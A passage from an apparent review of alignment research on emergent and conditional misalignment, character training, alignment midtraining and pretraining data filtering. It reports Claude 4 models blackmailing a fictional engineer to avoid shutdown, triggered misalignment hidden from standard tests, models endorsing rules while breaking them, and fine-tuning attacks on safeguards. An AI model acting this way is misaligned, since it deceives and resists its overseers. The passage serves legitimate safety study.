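Training Qwen on correct financial or medical advice first made it more misaligned after the financial dataset than no preparation did. In this narrow case, good training backfired, possibly because it taught the model more about giving advice, which the harmful examples could then redirect. Self-recognition training never made misalignment substantially worse, though it helped less when GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code.

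Tagade and colleagues also tried to weaken a model's identity. They used the same summaries but chose the "correct" answer at random, so the model couldn't learn to recognise itself. This made Qwen and Seed-OSS more misaligned, whether it came before or after the harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI's safety checks rejected every GPT-4.1 model that combined this training with harmful fine-tuning. The result fits the identity explanation, but training on random answers could damage a model whatever the task. A control that randomised the answers to an unrelated task would help to separate these explanations.

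Another of their findings favours the susceptibility claim. Leaving the system prompt that states the model's identity out of harmful fine-tuning substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Tagade and colleagues infer that harmful data can exploit a coherent, well-behaved character, which resembles the argument of *The AI Alignment Paradox*. They recommend that developers strengthen a model's character as well as specify it. A simpler explanation, however, is that any text that appears in both training and testing may help a model connect the two, even if the text has nothing to do with identity.

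Character training gives a model a consistent manner and set of values. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They described a character in about ten first-person statements and had a larger model answer prompts in that character. They then trained the smaller model to favour those answers over its own. Finally, they trained it on 12,000 texts it had generated by reflecting on its character or talking with a copy of itself.

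The researchers tested how deeply the character was ingrained by having the original model answer a question in its usual style, then asking the trained model to continue. A classifier scored whether the continuation was in character, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Model | Preferred answers only | With self-reflection as well |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
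| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The trained characters also persisted better than system-prompted ones when the models were told to stop role-playing. But Maiya and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models on harmful data afterwards, so their evidence concerns only prompts. The same method also produced a malicious character that gives subtly harmful advice, so a deeply trained character is not necessarily a good one. If a developer's reward is flawed, training that makes behaviour persistent will make the flaws persistent too. Jagadeesh and colleagues raise the same concern about their own approach.

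### Misalignment that needs a trigger

A fine-tuned model can pass every standard test and still be misaligned in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

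The researchers then examined several ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment from insecure code. For each method, they compared answers to Betley's questions with and without a cue from the harmful training data.

| Model and treatment | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 80% of the data replaced with good conversations | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
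| GPT-4o, 10,000 good conversations afterwards | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, users ask for the insecure code for teaching | Request framed as teaching material | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in good data therefore hid the misalignment more than it removed it. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, although a trace of misalignment remained. OpenAI had reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% misalignment, but that figure comes from questions without a coding cue.

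Inoculation prompting had a similar problem. The developer adds an instruction during training that would explain the bad behaviour, such as telling the model that it is malicious, then removes the instruction before release. GPT-4.1 models trained this way on insecure code behaved much better without a system prompt. But harmless prompts, including one that told the model to be truth-seeking, brought misaligned answers back. The same prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code.

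All of these treatments act during or after the harmful training. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a model strengthened beforehand, so we can't tell from their results whether such a model's resistance would be real. But their results do show that low misalignment scores on standard questions are not enough to establish resistance.

Most studies of prior training lack a necessary check, which is to test alignment using cues related to the harmful training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues report no alignment tests with medical cues after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and they gave their persona prompts to models without harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared safety-trained and helpful-only models on a fixed set of 44 questions, without cues chosen to match each training domain. Tagade and colleagues tested related system prompts for a defence that combines an inoculation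 prompt with the model's descriptions of itself during harmful training, but they report no such test for self-recognition training given in advance. Maiya and colleagues did no harmful fine-tuning, so the check does not apply to their study.

A simple test for conditional misalignment in the trait-trained model would be to ask the alignment questions again with a system prompt that describes a clinic, or to reword them as questions from a patient. Conditional misalignment would mean that a medical setting also brought out deception, hostility or other behaviour absent from the training data. The poor HealthBench scores can't replace this test, because the model learned to give bad medical advice directly from that data.

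The answer matters most where the cue is common. Suppose the trait-trained model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time in medical conversations and 5% of the time elsewhere, while the comparison model gave them 40% of the time everywhere. If a tenth of a general assistant's conversations were medical, the trait-trained model's overall rate would be 8.5%, so the earlier training would have prevented most of the misaligned answers. It would have prevented almost none in a hospital's assistant, where nearly every conversation is medical.

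## Alignment material in pretraining and midtraining

The defences so far act late in training, after a model has learned most of what it knows. Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuned models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, which is an argument for starting earlier. If developers could make that behaviour good, the drift would be less of a concern. Pretrained behaviour is currently mixed, because web text includes a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off.

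*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces some of Anthropic's own alignment failures to pretraining. In tests where Claude 4 models worked alone with tools, they sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to prevent a shutdown. Almost all their safety training had consisted of ordinary chat. The researchers concluded that where safety training has gaps, a model reverts to the behavior it learned in pretraining to predict from an AI in such a story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

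To change those expectations, developers have a language model write large numbers of documents about AI systems that behave well, often including the reasons for their choices. The documents look like ordinary text, such as news articles, textbook chapters and short stories. Developers then train the target model on them, either throughout pretraining or only in midtraining. When post-training later teaches the model to act as an AI assistant, it should already associate that role with behaving well. This is plausible because a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor during pretraining.

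### Pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary text, another on ordinary text with material about AI removed, and the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations choosing the aligned action in one model's data and the misaligned action in the other's.

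Each test question gave the model a choice between two actions and made the misaligned one tempting. In one question, an AI designing its successor can secretly make it loyal to itself. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

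| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples helped just as much on questions they didn't cover, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers. Adding these examples also helped more than removing text about AI.

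All four models then had the same assistant training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate on covered questions was 34% for the ordinary model and still 9% for the one with aligned examples. But the model with misaligned examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. This fits poorly with the theory, under which bad conduct learned in pretraining should have been hard to remove too.

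The timing results don't favour an early start much either. Some models were trained on synthetic documents only in midtraining, and others only in a further billion tokens of training at the very end. Both had about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model trained on them throughout. After assistant training, with only instructions on how to answer, the rates on uncovered questions were 9.6% for documents throughout, 21.6% for midtraining only and 12.6% for the very end. Adding the documents only at the very end therefore worked almost as well as including them throughout. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the higher rate for midtraining only may be noise.

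The Allen Institute's finished OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, which were trained without these documents, scored 11.7% and 11.4% on the same questions. Ordinary training can apparently produce a similar score, at least on a test with only two options per question.

### Later training in other directions

Tice and colleagues also trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The misalignment rates hardly changed, and the models showed no sign of the drift that Ji's theory predicts. This is encouraging, although nothing in the new data would have trained the models away from alignment.

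The team ran a harder test, for emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning all four models with LoRA on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and no kind of pretraining gave consistently better results. The model with aligned examples had started with by far the lowest misalignment rate, but this gave it no clear protection. After its financial training, it recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. By contrast, the model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on beneficial traits learned bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned.

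A much smaller artificial experiment is partly consistent with this null result. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned data in pretraining and found little effect on how widely misalignment spread from an easy task. But for a harder task, the spread seemed to depend on the pretraining data.

Ordinary capability training can also weaken or remove the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice's documents, either aligned or misaligned, and then on reasoning about mathematics, code and similar tasks. It left out safety training, which could have masked the effect. On Tice's own questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On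 more realistic conversations, these two models mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

If aligned and misaligned documents help equally, the benefit can't come from teaching the model that AI systems behave well. OpenAI suggests that the documents may just make alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour in later training. That would be useful, but it is different from having values that resist change.

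### A charter against a profit motive

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of resistance. It uses an invented world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews, so that the models would bring few existing associations to the task. Under the clerks' charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, any required specialty, and fewer than three voyages that week. The qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year gets the voyage, with further rules for ties. The charter doesn't mention cost. The rival motive is to hire the cheapest crew.

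The team used three base models: the 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3, and GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. Each model went through three stages.

1. In midtraining, it read synthetic documents about clerks who follow the charter, mixed in equal parts with ordinary text. Other copies read about clerks who maximise profit, or had only ordinary text.
2. It learned to act as an assistant from 100 million tokens of general conversations.
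3. It trained with LoRA on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so the examples fitted both motives.

The researchers then tested the models on assignments where the two motives conflict. After 190 million tokens of midtraining on the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it 90% of the time. The copy trained on text about profit followed the charter 5% of the time, and the copy given only ordinary text followed it 37% of the time. Midtraining therefore determined what the model learned from identical, ambiguous examples.

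Next, the team changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) so that the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%.

A simple calculation makes this less surprising. Imagine a learner that considers only two explanations of the examples, charter and profit, each of which gives its own choice a 99% probability. An ambiguous example fits both equally well and leaves the odds between them unchanged. Each conflicting example multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 99, so after n of them

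odds for profit = starting odds × 99ⁿ

Three examples would be enough to cancel a starting preference of nearly a million to one for the charter. Neural networks don't learn this neatly, but the reasoning suggests that midtraining mainly determines behaviour that fine-tuning doesn't settle. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the effect of midtraining still disappeared in another version where 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, which gave the model no net reason to switch.

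### Larger models and larger doses

The table shows how often models followed the charter when the motives disagreed. The last column is for copies that had no charter documents.

| Base model | Midtraining tokens | Ambiguous examples only | With 164 profit examples | With 164 profit examples, no charter documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 50 million | 65% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 190 million | 75% | 5% | 10% |
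| GLM-4.5-Air, about 110 billion | 190 million | 90% | 13% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, about 110 billion | 1 billion | 89% | 17% | Not tested |

Larger models adopted the charter more strongly. A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, which the team tested separately, barely learned it. But the larger models also lost almost everything they had gained. The 12-billion-parameter model fell by 56 points and GLM-4.5-Air by 77, so they look more susceptible if judged by the size of the drop. GLM-4.5-Air still finished slightly better than the others, but it belongs to a different family from the Gemma models, so its size may not be the reason.

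After the same dose of 50 million tokens, the smaller Gemma model fell from 65% to 9% and the larger one from 62% to 8%, a negligible difference.

More midtraining did little to increase resistance. Increasing it from 5 million to 190 million tokens raised the larger Gemma model's score on ambiguous examples from 48% to 75%, but with the profit examples the model scored 5% at both amounts. For GLM-4.5-Air, about five times as much midtraining raised the final score from 13% to 17%. Most of these figures come from one training run each, so a four-point difference could be chance.

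The one clear case of resistance was in the other direction. After training on documents about profit, GLM-4.5-Air was given 164 examples that favoured the charter, but it still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, and followed the charter 38% of the time. The preference for profit may have been harder to change because the model already leaned that way, since the copy trained only on ordinary text chose the cheapest crew 55% of the time after ambiguous examples. The Gemma models trained on profit documents didn't show this resistance.

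### Endorsing rules without following them

A developer who only interviewed the model would have missed the reversal. Baines and colleagues quizzed two copies of GLM-4.5-Air on the charter, asked how they would pick a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas between following a rule and saving money. The copy trained on 164 profit examples answered almost exactly like the one that wasn't. It answered questions about the charter correctly and endorsed it, but mostly hired the cheapest crew when it had a voyage to assign.

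The charter still had some influence on this model, since it followed the rules more often when doing so cost little extra. The copy trained only on ambiguous examples followed them about equally often at every price the team tried.

Midtraining also generalised poorly to rules that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. The team fine-tuned models on examples that followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven deciding rules, so the other two appeared only in the charter documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents, and the larger Gemma model followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that worked through cases under the two rules with general descriptions of the rules. This matters for safety because midtraining's main appeal is that it might cover situations nobody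 thought to demonstrate.

Replacing the last stage with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without written reasoning, charter documents made a difference of only 8 points. With reasoning on, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

The experiment is limited because assigning crews is a simple task and the charter is an arbitrary set of rules with little support elsewhere in the pretraining text. Honesty and care for other people appear throughout that text and might hold up better. Baines and colleagues also note that they worked from public descriptions of midtraining, and they expect the leading laboratories to have more effective methods. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the published technique than against the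 methods Anthropic or OpenAI uses.

### Results in favour of midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, got much better results by training on documents that explain the values behind a model's rules. They tested how often models took harmful actions as agents. Qwen2.5 32B initially misbehaved 68% of the time. Fine-tuning on good answers with written reasoning reduced the rate to 48%, and training on the documents before fine-tuning reduced it to 5%. For Qwen3 32B, fine-tuning alone reduced the rate from 54% to 14%, and adding the documents brought it down to 7%. Baines and colleagues summarise the study and have repeated part of it.

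In the repeat experiment, Baines's group replaced some of the good answers with answers that violated the model's rules. The table gives the misbehaviour rates for Qwen2.5.

| Share of bad answers | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |
| 20% | Higher than with documents | 67% |

The model with documents was more resistant by two of the three measures. It misbehaved less at every share of bad answers tested, and it took roughly ten times as many bad answers to return it to about its original rate. By the third measure it was less resistant, because it lost more from the first 2% of bad answers, 25 points compared with 21. Qwen3 took more bad answers to reverse, returning to its original rate only when 80% of the answers were bad.

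Li's group had reported that misbehaviour rose less steeply with bad answers. But their graph for Qwen2.5 starts at about 50% misbehaviour with no bad answers, while their main result for the same condition is 5%. A model that starts near its original rate has little room to get worse. Baines's group retested the released model and found that it misbehaved 3% of the time, which supports the lower figure.

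The 2% of bad examples did much less damage in Li's set-up than in the charter experiment. One likely reason is that the other 98% of examples supported the model's rules in Li's set-up but were neutral in the charter experiment. Midtraining seems to work best when later training agrees with it. According to a one-line summary by Baines's group, another 2026 study, by Cho and colleagues, similarly found weaker benefits when models had to resist active pressure or conflicting training.

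Anthropic also tested its methods under favourable conditions. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model had generalised. In another experiment, the benefit of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. Nobody tested how much of the benefit would survive fine-tuning on harmful data. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

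Good conduct could also be taught later. The same team trained Claude Sonnet 4, already a finished assistant, on 3 million tokens of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including one for blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%.

### Removing knowledge instead of adding values

Filtering dangerous topics out of pretraining data has withstood long and deliberate attacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. In a looser version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and the harmless ones were kept. Filtering didn't measurably reduce the models'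 general ability.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers related to such threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still had much less knowledge of the subject than an unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of those safeguards, didn't restore the knowledge either.

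The two attacks required different changes, which limits the comparison with 164 examples. GLM-4.5-Air could already compare prices, so the examples only had to change which of two familiar criteria it used. Similarly, a safety-trained model that refuses a request may still contain the answer, so an attacker only needs to stop it from refusing. A filtered model doesn't contain the answer, so the attacker has to find the missing facts and teach them, and knowing some of them doesn't reveal the rest. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good data to be an attacker's main obstacle, since running the training for a few thousand more steps costs little.

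The filtered models lacked knowledge of biological threats, but they still answered questions about them when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of such text prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried.

Filtering has worked much less well against bad behaviour that takes no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. Earlier studies had found that such filtering sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack with prompts, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Similarly, Tice's filtered model had seen very little about misaligned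 AI, yet training on a narrow set of bad medical, financial or sporting advice was enough to make it broadly misaligned.
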